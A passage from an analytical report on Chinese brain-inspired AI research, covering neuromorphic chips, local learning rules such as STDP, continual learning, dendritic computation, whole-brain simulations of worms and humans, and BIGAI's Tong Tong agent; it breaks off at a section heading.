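Brain-inspired chips can learn efficiently on a small scale. *All On-Board* (2026) describes a Loihi 2 chip that learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with both the network and the simulation running on the chip. It used less than a thousandth of the energy that an ordinary processor used per successful training run, though a smaller share of its runs succeeded. Training on an Nvidia V100 GPU also took about 1,000 times as much energy as training on the Loihi 2. But the task was too small to use much of the GPU's capacity, so the ratio doesn't apply to language models.

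Intel hopes that neuromorphic language models will one day learn continuously, which could save gigawatt-hours by making periodic retraining unnecessary. Darwin 3 can already change its connections while it runs, using local learning rules instead of backpropagation. Neuromorphic chips could replace GPUs for training large models if such rules could train a large network as well as backpropagation does.

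## BrainCog and learning rules taken from biology

Zeng Yi's laboratory at the CAS Institute of Automation has gathered many biological learning rules into BrainCog, an open-source platform for building spiking networks and simulating brains. *Brain-Cog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022; published in *Patterns* in 2023) describes the platform as a set of building blocks. Users choose a neuron model, a way of turning input into pulses, and a rule for changing connections. The neuron models range from a simple integrator to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. BrainCog also includes ready-made models of brain areas such as the hippocampus and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select actions. The platform runs on PyTorch, a standard package for conventional deep learning.

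BrainCog's components cover five groups of cognitive functions and correspond to 28 areas of the mammalian brain.

| Function | Example | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and learning | Recognising handwritten digits, trained without labels | 97.9% correct |
| Decision-making | Playing Flappy Bird, a simple video game | Similar to a human player |
| Motor control | A humanoid robot that plays the piano from a score | No score given |
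| Knowledge and reasoning | Memorising 331 classical piano pieces | 99% accuracy in recalling the notes |
| Social cognition | Three identical robots, each looking for its own reflection in a mirror | Each robot can identify its reflection |

These examples are separate networks, each wired for its own task. The team has built an engine called BORN to show how components can work together, but BrainCog is still a toolkit, not a general agent. BrainCog also includes simulations of whole brains, from mouse to human.

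### Why Zeng wants to copy the brain

Zeng holds that only AI that mirrors the brain can be meaningful and beneficial. In *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues call today's AI "only seemingly intelligent information processing" because it has no self. They start from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and conclude that a machine with no awareness of its own thoughts does not really think.

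They propose to build a self in five levels. At the lowest level, an agent perceives its surroundings and learns from them. At the next three, it forms a model of its own body, learns what its actions cause, and infers what others think and feel. At the top, it has an abstract idea of its identity, values and goals. Each level is supposed to improve the ones below it through feedback, and BrainCog supplies the components.

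Much of this argument depends on what "thinking" means. A language model could perform most cognitive tasks as well as people do, and Zeng could still say that it doesn't think. But he and his colleagues also claim that a self helps an agent learn and adapt. Researchers could test this by adding the higher levels to an agent and measuring whether it learns new tasks faster than the same agent without them.

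Even if general intelligence needs a self, it may not need spiking neurons. The five levels describe functions, such as predicting where an arm will move, that ordinary networks can also learn. The brain is worth studying because its design works, but other designs may work too.

The mirror experiment illustrates how much the existing components can do. Three identical robots wave their arms at random in front of a mirror. During training, each robot learns to link the angle of its arm with the angle it sees. In the test, it predicts how its reflection should move and picks the image that matches. This is a sensible model of one part of self-recognition, but a short conventional program that compares two lists of angles could pass the same test.

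### How a connection learns from two neurons

Unlike backpropagation, a local rule uses only what is available at the connection itself, mainly the activity of the two neurons it joins. The best-known local rule for spiking networks is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). With Δt for the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike, the weight changes by

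Δw = A₊ · exp(−Δt / τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · exp(Δt / τ₋) if Δt < 0

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart.

Suppose both As are 0.1, both τs are 20 milliseconds, and the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 has a weight of 0.5. If neuron 1 fires and neuron 2 follows 5 milliseconds later, the weight rises by 0.1 × exp(−0.25) = 0.078, to 0.578. If neuron 2 fires 5 milliseconds before neuron 1, the weight falls by the same amount, to 0.422. A gap of 40 milliseconds changes the weight by only 0.014. The rule therefore strengthens inputs that could have helped make the neuron fire and weakens those that came too late.

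STDP cannot tell whether it was useful for the neuron to fire. Brains have chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, that can reach many connections at once and signal that something good or bad has happened. Reward-modulated STDP imitates this with a broadcast signal. The result of the STDP formula does not change the weight immediately, but goes into a fading record called an eligibility trace, e. When a reward r arrives, the weight changes by

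Δw = r · e

In the example, the trace e starts at 0.078. If it loses a tenth of its value at every time step and the reward comes after five steps, it has fallen to 0.046 by then. A reward of 1 then raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.546, a punishment of −1 lowers it to 0.454, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. Every connection receives the same r, but only recently active connections have a trace, so only their weights change.

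Like the formula for training a language model with rewards, R · ∇ log p(y | x), this formula multiplies a reward by a quantity specific to each weight. In the language model, backpropagation calculates this quantity by following the weight's influence through all the later layers. In reward-modulated STDP, the quantity depends only on when the two neurons joined by the weight spike, so it leaves out the weight's effects on later neurons.

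That means the local rule takes little computation but is imprecise. If a network with a million connections receives a reward, every connection with a positive trace gets stronger, including many that contributed nothing. Only repeated trials can average out these mistaken increases, and larger networks tend to need more trials. Backpropagation computes a separate correction for each of the million weights from a single example.

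### How well local rules train a network

The BrainCog team ran into this weakness with STDP. Zeng and colleagues explain that the rule has no global information, so neurons coordinate poorly and fire in a disorderly way. The team added mechanisms that filter each neuron's input, adjust its threshold, and let neurons inhibit each other so that they don't all learn the same features.

The table gives accuracy for three of BrainCog's training methods. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs. Each has ten categories.

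| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDP with the added mechanisms, no labels | 97.9% | 87.0% | – |
| Feedback that sets a target for each layer, with surrogate gradients | 98.23% | 89.68% | – |
| Backpropagation with surrogate gradients, adjusted for spikes | 99.58% | – | 92.33% |

On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, these accuracies correspond to 210 errors for STDP and 42 for backpropagation. The STDP network had a harder task because it learned without labels. Zeng and colleagues considered its score the best for an unsupervised network of this kind, though MNIST is among the easiest tests in machine learning.

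STDP looked better when training examples were scarce. With 200 examples, the STDP network scored 81.45% on MNIST, compared with 79.77% for an ordinary network of similar structure. With 10 examples, the scores were 51.45% and 47.12%. These results modestly support the idea that biological rules need less data. However, both networks were trained from scratch, and a network pretrained on other images would be a stronger baseline.

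For harder tasks, BrainCog mostly relies on backpropagation. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that spiking networks trained with plasticity rules or surrogate gradients need a lot of memory and do worse than ordinary networks on complex data, so they also offer tools to convert a trained ordinary network into a spiking one. Their network for Atari games is a spiking version of the deep Q-network, a well-known reinforcement-learning method, and did better than the basic original.

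Other Chinese groups also use approximate gradients. In *Brain-Inspired Architecture for Spiking Neural Networks*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from a CAS robotics laboratory in Shenyang, train a network with surrogate gradients and let it learn how to turn its input into spikes. The SpikingBrain team also trains its model with backpropagation, then adds the spikes afterward.

Researchers continue to improve local learning rules. Ororbia (2024), in *Contrastive signal–dependent plasticity*, reports a method for training recurrent spiking networks that consistently outperforms other biologically plausible methods and does not need the additional feedback connections that some of them require. However, beating other local rules is much easier than beating backpropagation.

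Zeng's group has also combined the two kinds of learning. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2023, Shen Guobin, Zeng and colleagues used STDP to choose the wiring of a spiking network with forward and backward connections and both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They called this search for useful circuits evolution, although it did not involve a population evolving over generations. Signals from the network's overall error then adjusted the weights. The resulting networks were among the best spiking networks on CIFAR-10 and several event-camera datasets, and roughly matched ordinary networks in reinforcement learning.

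According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Propose Strategy for Studying Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence* (2023), Zeng sees the work as an idea for research into general brain-inspired intelligence. Researchers tested the networks on image recognition and simple simulated tasks, training each network separately. The results suggest that more varied wiring helps spiking networks, but not that it makes a single network more general.

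### Protecting old skills

Advocates of biological rules have a better argument in catastrophic forgetting, because brains clearly handle it well. It can happen even in a network with two weights. If task A needs the first weight to be 2 and does not use the second, training might end at (2, 0). If task B then needs the weights to add up to 5, gradient descent moves both equally and stops at (3.5, 1.5). Task B now works, but task A fails because the first weight is no longer 2. Weights of (2, 3) would have satisfied both tasks, but nothing in the training for task B favoured them.

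One remedy is to make important weights harder to change. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* describes a 2015 experiment on living animals in which different movement tasks strengthened connections on separate branches of a neuron. Findings of this kind inspired two methods from 2017, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

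Loss = loss on task B + (λ / 2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after task A, Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on it, and λ sets how strong the protection is. In the example, F is high for the first weight and zero for the second, so training moves the second weight and reaches (2, 3). Both methods still use backpropagation.

Zhang Tielin, Xu Bo and colleagues applied neuromodulation to the same problem in *Science Advances* in 2023. Poo Mu-ming was a co-author, and the study follows the programme that he and Xu proposed that year. The team's algorithm uses an expected outcome to set the level of a simulated neuromodulator at selected connections, and this level determines how much the connections strengthen or weaken. They tested it on five series of recognition tasks, such as identifying handwritten digits, in which new categories arrived one after another. The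 method caused much less forgetting than ordinary training and needed less computation. Maps of the weight changes showed that the algorithm had changed only a small, targeted set of connections, which may explain these results.

This is some of the best evidence for Xu and Poo's approach, because it tests a biological mechanism on a fault they attribute to conventional networks. But the tasks were small and came in separate stages, each with its own categories. A language model has to preserve grammar, facts, programming skills and much else, and new text can affect many of these at once.

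Groups abroad have tried other mechanisms from the brain:

- Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, imitate the way the brain reactivates old patterns. Their network generates its own examples of earlier tasks and practises them along with the new one. They note that the basic form of this method had worked on toy examples, and that scaling it up was the difficulty.
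- Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, trained a spiking network on different versions of a foraging task. Phases that resembled sleep moved the weights toward values that worked for both the old task and the new one, much like (2, 3) in the example.
- *A survey and perspective on neuromorphic continual learning systems* describes a local rule that deliberately lets unimportant weights fade, so that a network of fixed size has room for new tasks.

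### Richer neurons

Some Chinese researchers think the main weakness of artificial networks is that their units are too simple. In *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, He Linxuan, Li Guoqi and colleagues distinguished between external complexity, which comes from adding units, and internal complexity, which comes from making each unit richer. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one changing variable, its potential. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron has four, the potential and three that describe how far its ion channels are open. The team showed mathematically that one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron can behave like four leaky neurons that are wired in a particular way and have parameters that change over time. In small recognition and control tasks, a network of the richer neurons matched a larger network of simple ones.

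The result supports the claim that fewer neurons can do the same work, but it does not establish that they need fewer resources to do it. Four leaky neurons also have four potentials between them, so the complexity has moved inside the unit. Richer neurons would be more efficient only if a computer could run or train one of them with fewer resources than the group it replaces.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. BrainCog's Flappy Bird network did about equally well with leaky neurons and with simplified Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. But in its model of working memory, replacing the properties of rodent neurons with those of human neurons made the network recall images more accurately, without any change to its wiring.

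*BrainFuse* (2026) compares how well the two neuron models reproduce the activity of a cortical cell. The Hodgkin–Huxley model had smaller errors, including under conditions outside the training data, and predicted spike timing better. But the target activity came from a detailed simulation, and such simulations generally use equations of the Hodgkin–Huxley type. The test shows that more detailed neuron models imitate biology better, which is useful for brain research, but it does not measure intelligence.

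Li hopes to bring such neurons into language models, although SpikingBrain 1.0 and 2.0 still use very simple ones. In 2024, his group won stable funding from a CAS and finance ministry programme for young teams, for a project on general brain-inspired models with internal complexity. Li says in Zhao Guangli's *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* (2026), a profile of the group, that the money lets him concentrate on research instead of constantly looking for grants.

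### Computation inside a single neuron

A study published in *Science* on 16 October 2026 gave supporters of richer neuron models new biological evidence. Xu Ninglong's team at the CAS Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology trained mice to classify sounds as high or low. The boundary between the two changed without warning, so the mice had to work out the new one from their rewards.

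The team used two-photon microscopy, which can image parts of a single cell, to watch neurons in the auditory cortex. *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, a 2025 preprint on the same task, identifies them as layer 5 cells that send signals to deeper parts of the brain. Each neuron's long branch, the apical dendrite, mainly represented the rule that the mouse had inferred, while the cell body mainly represented the sound. The neuron combined the two signals nonlinearly, doing more than adding them up.

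The researchers also used light to silence the dendrites while they watched the cell bodies. The signal for the animal's choice became much weaker, according to Taiyuan News's *新研究发现单个神经元即可完成高级认知计算* (2026). This makes the finding much stronger, because imaging alone could show only that the dendrite's activity correlates with the rule. In July, another study in *Science* had found that dendrites can act separately from the cell body, depending on an animal's goal, according to The Transmitter's *dendrites compute independently of cell body*.

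The experiment shows that one neuron can combine a rule with a sound, which is a narrower claim than Xu Ninglong's comparison of a dendrite to a supercomputer that can do the work of several networked computers. It does not show that the neuron works out the rule by itself, because that information may reach the dendrite from many other cells. In principle, even a simple artificial unit could do the final step by subtracting the boundary from the pitch and firing if the result is positive. The difficult part is inferring the boundary from a few rewards.

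*神经元新发现或将重塑人工智能* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, reports that AI needs at least 10,000 times as much training as people do for language and image recognition, and suggests that the new mechanism could lead to AI that forms hypotheses quickly and learns rules from a few examples. The underlying study is about mice, though, and tested no AI system. In *Flexible and Scalable Deep Dendritic Spiking Neural Networks with Multiple Nonlinear Branching*, Huang, Fang, Li Guoqi and colleagues (2024) had already added branches of this kind to deep spiking networks, so researchers have a way to test the idea.

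Dendrites may also help prevent forgetting. SyNergy (2026), a neuroscience research cluster in Munich, describes a model in which the brain controls learning separately in each dendrite. The model combined flexible learning with stable memory, and the researchers suggest it could inspire continual learning in artificial networks.

Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) adds that the brain stores a rule permanently by slowly strengthening connections, and only after confirming the rule several times. Until then, it can use the rule without a lasting change. Language models have a similar division between quick and slow learning. They can follow a new rule as soon as someone puts it in the prompt, while training changes the weights slowly. But they normally have no automatic way to move useful information from the prompt into the weights.

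### How language models take in new knowledge

Developers have several ways to give a finished language model new information, and most of them leave the weights alone.

| Method | Where the information goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text that the model reads for the current task | It is lost afterwards, and long texts need more computation |
| Retrieval | A database or search engine, which supplies relevant passages | The model may not find the right passage |
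| Memory files | Notes that the model writes and reads again later | The model has to choose what to record and when to look |
| Further training | The weights | It can damage earlier knowledge and skills |

The first three methods do not change the network, so they cannot cause catastrophic forgetting. They also make mistakes easy to correct, because deleting a wrong note is simpler than finding a wrong fact among billions of weights. They work best for facts and instructions, since a skill that takes a lot of practice is harder to put into notes.

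Further training is therefore where biological rules could help most, but conventional methods have also improved. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a large set of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that were used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they taught it the same facts by retraining all the weights. As in Zhang and Xu's algorithm, the benefit came from changing a few well-chosen connections, but this method uses backpropagation.

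Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on demonstrations, even when both reach the same level on the new task. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own responses, which keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. The developers of K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 train separate copies of a model in different skills before combining them, which keeps the copies from overwriting each other's skills during training.

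None of these methods amounts to lifelong learning, so the critics are right about this difference from the brain. But biological learning rules have not beaten conventional methods at scale either. They have succeeded on digits, small images and simple games, and none of the Chinese systems described here uses a local rule to train a competitive language model. The most widely used ideas from neuroscience, such as protecting important weights and replaying old examples, supplement backpropagation rather than replace it. A convincing test would train two language models on the same sequence of new subjects, one with a local rule and one with the best conventional method, and compare what each has learned and forgotten.

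## Simulating nervous systems: from a worm to a human-sized model

The most literal version of the brain-inspired route is to map a nervous system, simulate it on a computer and expect intelligence to follow. Huang Tiejun, who counts brain emulation among his three paths to general AI, argues that engineers do not have to understand intelligence first. He thinks it unwise to delay general AI until scientists explain how the brain produces intelligence, which is one of the hardest questions in science. Engineers could copy the brain's neurons and connections, give the machine senses and a body, and train it. Huang notes that people have long built things by imitation and cites the first aeroplane as a success.

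Other Chinese scientists prefer the opposite order. *From Brain Science to Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review, recommends learning how the brain works and then simulating it. But Huang's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has had "super-brain" systems among its goals since 2018 and has built its own simulation platforms. Hannas and colleagues describe this path as reverse-engineering a brain "on the assumption that what emerges is intelligence". The argument needs four premises:

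- The map records everything that affects how the network behaves, or researchers can work out the rest.
- Researchers can test whether the copy works like the original.
- Computers can run the copy fast enough for it to learn.
- The copy turns out to be intelligent, at once or after an education.

The last premise is plausible for an exact copy of a human brain, because human brains are intelligent. The first three are harder to satisfy.

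*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Huang's argument requires an emulation. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory itself, or report that it was missing.

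### BAAIWorm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, is the obvious place to start. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986 and have published about ten more since. BAAIWorm, which appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024, simulates the worm's neurons, body and surroundings together. Ma Lei of Peking University led the work, and Huang is a co-author.

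The university's National Biomedical Imaging Center describes a simulation of the "entire 302-neuron" system in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues, however, report that the model contains 136 neurons, 45% of the total, and leave the complete network for future work.

The team divided each of those 136 neurons into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and gave the model 14 types of ion channel. For five representative neurons, they could check the simulated currents against electrical recordings from real cells. They set the properties of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.

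The wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. The team therefore used an optimisation program to adjust the strengths and other properties of the connections until the simulated neurons were active together in roughly the same pattern as real ones. The real pattern came from calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow. The program did not have to follow strictly what biologists know about each neuron's chemical transmitter, which largely determines whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

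The team compared correlations between pairs of neurons, which run from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together). The mean squared error is 0.076, so the typical error is its square root, about 0.28. If two real neurons have a correlation of 0.6, the model might give 0.32 or 0.88. The model captures the broad pattern but can be far off for individual pairs.

The simulated body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles and moves in a simplified fluid. The concentration of food around the worm drives the sensory neurons, the network drives the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration that the worm senses next. OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, supplied BAAIWorm with cell shapes and a body model. OpenWorm itself had sent signals only from the neurons to the body.

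BAAIWorm reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl toward food, and the team compared its path with that of real worms. When the researchers removed the connections or the neurons' branches, the activity pattern broke down and the simulated worm moved forward less well. This confirms that the simulated network drives the movement, but most networks would fail without their connections. A more informative test would be to disable one neuron at a time and check whether the model fails in the same way as a real worm with the same damage.

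Real worms also learn which smells go with food, avoid harmful temperatures, search for mates and sleep. Forty years after the first wiring map, accurate crawling is still a goal for simulated worms. OpenWorm's *DD002* (February 2026) set a target for its own model of all 302 neurons, which is to match measurements of real worms' crawling to within 15%.

### Realistic movement from the wrong brain

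Reproducing a behaviour is weaker evidence than it appears. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm nervous system to the simulated body of a fruit fly. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses (the contact points between neurons), partly following BAAIWorm. They routed signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random. A separate artificial network learned through reinforcement learning to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs.

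The resulting model walked very much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring cannot contain instructions for walking. All the learning took place in the artificial network at the output. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's nervous system.

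This criticism applies only in part to BAAIWorm, which has the right body and was also checked by its developers against recordings of single cells and of the whole network. But it is evidence about worms because of those checks, and its crawling alone would not be enough.

### What a wiring map leaves out

The same map of connections can describe circuits that behave differently. Suppose neuron C receives ten synapses from neuron A and five from neuron B. If all of them excite C equally, the total input is 15 units and C becomes active. If B's synapses inhibit C and are each three times as strong as A's, the total is 10 − 15 = −5, and C stays silent.

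Electron microscopes, the source of nearly all synapse-level maps, show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. The main gaps are these:

| Missing from the map | Why it matters | Situation in the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and effect of each synapse | Determines whether one neuron excites or silences another | BAAIWorm's developers had to fit them |
| Properties of each cell | Determine how it responds to the same input | Few neurons have electrical recordings |
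| Chemical signals outside synapses | Can affect neurons that have no direct connection | Over 300 signalling peptides, which the models omit |
| Plasticity | Changes connections with experience | A map comes from a dead animal at one moment |

Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team used light to activate single neurons in worms and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different paths from those expected from the wiring, because chemicals also travelled outside the synapses.

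Up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between worms of the same age. Since all these worms still behave like worms, many details may not matter, and an approximate copy would then be good enough. But it may instead be that unmapped properties of each worm compensate for the differences, in which case a map without those properties will be misleading.

Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing values, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The most complete recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and 80% of a young zebrafish's, usually too slowly to show individual spikes. One group used recordings of 284 worms to predict the worm's neural activity directly, without modelling the biology, and succeeded for up to about 20 seconds. Extending the forecast from 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from roughly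 8,400 worms.

### Flies, mice and monkeys

The fruit fly provides the best support so far for the idea that structure reveals function. Its brain is about 500 times larger than the worm's, and several groups have mapped it in adults. One map, completed in 2025, covers an entire male central nervous system. Models that combine these maps with simple neurons have correctly predicted which circuits take part in feeding and grooming. In 2025, researchers also used a simulation based on the wiring to identify a circuit that generates the rhythm of walking. These successes are limited to reflexes and routine movements. Brunton and colleagues object to calling such models "uploads" of a fly, as some people have, because researchers still don't know how thousands of the fly's sensory and motor neurons connect to its body.

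Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The last column of the table below shows $100 multiplied by the number of neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapse-level map | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | $10 million |
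| Mouse | About 100 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | $10 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | $8.6 trillion |

The figures for mice and humans could be much too high or much too low. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, but AI is quickly reducing how much people have to check. Images of a whole human brain at this resolution would also be hard to store, because they would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. The zebrafish map should be complete within a few years. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a map of a mammal's brain difficult but possible, but they expect recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future.

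Chinese mapping projects mostly work at a coarser scale. Hannas and colleagues distinguish three levels: the connections between whole regions, as seen in brain scans; the "mesoscale", or where populations of similar neurons send their fibres; and the microscale of single synapses. The institute in Suzhou slices and images whole mammalian brains to identify neuron types and circuits. Poo Mu-ming's centre in Shanghai studies connections at the mesoscale and between regions, and uses cloned monkeys to reduce differences between animals. China also has the world's largest supply of laboratory monkeys, which gives it an advantage in mapping brains similar to ours.

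A mesoscale map of a monkey's brain would be valuable to neuroscientists, but it would not list the individual connections that Huang's method needs. Du Jiulin, a deputy director of Poo's centre, leads a project to map the zebrafish brain down to its synapses. As of 2025, no group had a complete synapse-level map of a mammal's brain.

### Fudan's human-sized model

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai started with the human brain, using medical scans instead of a wiring map to simulate it. In *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI* (Feng, 2023), Feng Jianfeng, who directs the university's brain-inspired AI institute, argues that ChatGPT imitates only the small area of the brain that produces language, whereas the meanings of words involve regions all over the brain. He concludes that, because the brain works only as a whole, simulating all of it at the level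 of cells will explain cognition and then lead to general intelligence.

Even if Feng is right that a single region is not enough, a model may not need to include every cell. The Virtual Brain represents each region with a set of equations instead of simulating its neurons, and Feng himself names it as one of the most successful results of the European Union's ten-year Human Brain Project. Doctors are testing it as an aid to treating epilepsy.

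*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes Fudan's model, which appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. The model has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion connections, and it ran on 14,012 GPUs. The team scanned Feng's own brain and divided the image into about 24,000 small cubes, or voxels. The amount of grey matter in a voxel determined how many neurons it received. A second type of scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, determined how likely neurons in two voxels were to connect. The software drew connections at random from these probabilities. The cortical layers follow a wiring plan from the visual cortex of cats.

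To make the model behave like Feng's brain, the team used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Its fitting method resembles one that weather forecasters use. In simplified form, the correction at each step is

new setting = old setting + gain × (measured signal − simulated signal)

If the scan shows 1.2, the model produces 1.0 and the gain is 0.5, the setting rises by 0.1. The settings here are the strengths of the synapses in a voxel. The team fitted a smaller model with 200 million neurons, then used the results to choose the strengths in the full model.

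With the subject at rest, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93. The method had adjusted the strengths over time to follow these same signals, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. In a harder test, the subject looked at a picture for three seconds and rated how pleasant it was, 30 times in all. The team fitted only the input to the main visual area and let the activity spread through the rest of the model. The correlation was 0.98 in the visual area but averaged 0.53 across the brain.

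The ratings that the team derived from the model had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. But the model's input came from scans of the subject's visual cortex during the task, not from the pictures themselves, and those scans may already have contained information about the rating. A separate statistical formula, trained on the subject's real brain activity, then converted the simulated activity into scores.

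*Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that varied the size of a similar model, without the cerebellum, from 50 million to 20 billion neurons. Larger versions resembled the scans more closely. The team attributes this partly to averaging over more neurons, which reduces noise. The resemblance fell when the researchers replaced long-range connections with local ones, so the brain's large-scale layout also seems to matter. When they cut the links from the main visual area to the two visual pathways, the match in the hippocampus dropped from 0.49 to 0.41, with little effect elsewhere. Being able to run experiments that nobody could do on a person is a good reason to build such models.

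### Why 86 billion neurons are not enough

Fudan's model has as many neurons as a person but none of a person's knowledge or skills. Similarly, a language model with random weights has as many parameters as a trained one but produces nonsense. What someone has learned depends largely on which neurons connect and how strongly, and Fudan's scans cannot show this. A voxel in the cortex contains about 830,000 simulated neurons, and the scanner returns one number for all of them every 0.8 seconds. The model averages about two billion connections per voxel. A vast number of different networks would therefore fit the same scans, and nearly all of them would lack Feng's memories.

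The model cannot learn either, because its connections don't change with experience. Lu and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of delays between neurons and the shortage of synapses. Neurons in the model's cortex receive about 1,000 connections on average, while real ones can have as many as 10,000.

Even if it had learning rules, the model would run too slowly to learn from years of experience. One second of brain activity takes between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate, depending on how often the neurons fire. At the faster speed, giving the model 20 years of experience would take 1,300 years. Better hardware, such as specialised chips, could help. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single modern GPU has enough processing speed for a mouse-sized network of simple neurons, but only a fraction of the one to two terabytes of memory the network needs.

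### Whether partial principles could be enough

Advocates can reply that AI needs only the principles that make brains work well, not a complete brain. *From small brains to smart machines*, a review of research on the worm, recommends the worm's compact circuits and constant feedback from its body as a model for small, robust networks that could steer robots. *OpenWorm*, an overview of the OpenWorm project, cites the idea that such feedback might help AI learn from less data than deep learning needs. Huang's aeroplane analogy fits this reply better than it fits his own argument, because the first aeroplanes had wings like a bird's but did not flap them.

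Ordinary deep learning provides a precedent. Feng compares its image-recognition networks to one pathway of the visual system, and those networks became useful long before anyone could simulate a whole brain. But he is sceptical of some newer examples. He says a published report overclaims when it states that an algorithm from the worm can drive a car.

The reply would gain support if a network wired like a worm's or fly's nervous system learned new tasks faster, or coped better with unfamiliar conditions, than one with the same number of connections shuffled. Both networks would need the same training and the same freedom to adjust their weights. Fudan's rewiring experiment had a similar control, but it measured resemblance to brain scans rather than ability. The advantage would also have to persist in larger networks and on tasks unlike those the animal performs. Such a result would justify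 borrowing particular circuits from the brain, but it would weaken the case for simulating all 86 billion neurons.

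## Tong Tong: an embodied agent driven by values

Zhu Songchun's programme at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) models a small child's mind without modelling neurons. Its best-known product is Tong Tong, a software agent that looks like a little girl, acts in a simulated home and sets its own tasks. The programme is a weak form of brain-inspired AI (BI-AI) because it imitates cognition and child development, and its systems can be built from ordinary neural networks.

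The programme has official backing. BIGAI and Peking University founded a state key laboratory in 2023 with Zhu as its director, and Beijing's 2024 government work report mentioned Tong Tong, according to a 2026 World Robot Conference brochure.

### Small data and big tasks

Zhu calls his approach "small data for large tasks" in *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of his 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. He contrasts it with "large data for small tasks", the statistical approach that he says he helped to pioneer in the United States from the early 1990s. Developers using that approach train a system on a huge number of examples to do one narrow job, such as labelling photographs. Zhu wants an agent that learns from a few examples and copes with many situations because it understands causes and has its own goals.

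The contrast fits the image classifiers of the 2010s better than language models, which need enormous amounts of data but can do many things with it. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), including Zhu, accept that language models generalise across tasks within language. They object that the models can't handle the surprises of physical and social life and don't decide for themselves what to do. They imagine a small child asking a household AI for sharp scissors, or the AI finding a crying baby on the floor without having been trained for this.

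Zhu told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice what needs doing, and make decisions based on values. Peng and colleagues defend the first condition by arguing that if 100 tasks are not enough to make a system general, 101 are not enough either, so no finite number is. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap. Generality can be a matter of degree, and people have only been observed completing a finite number of tasks.

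### Why text might not be enough

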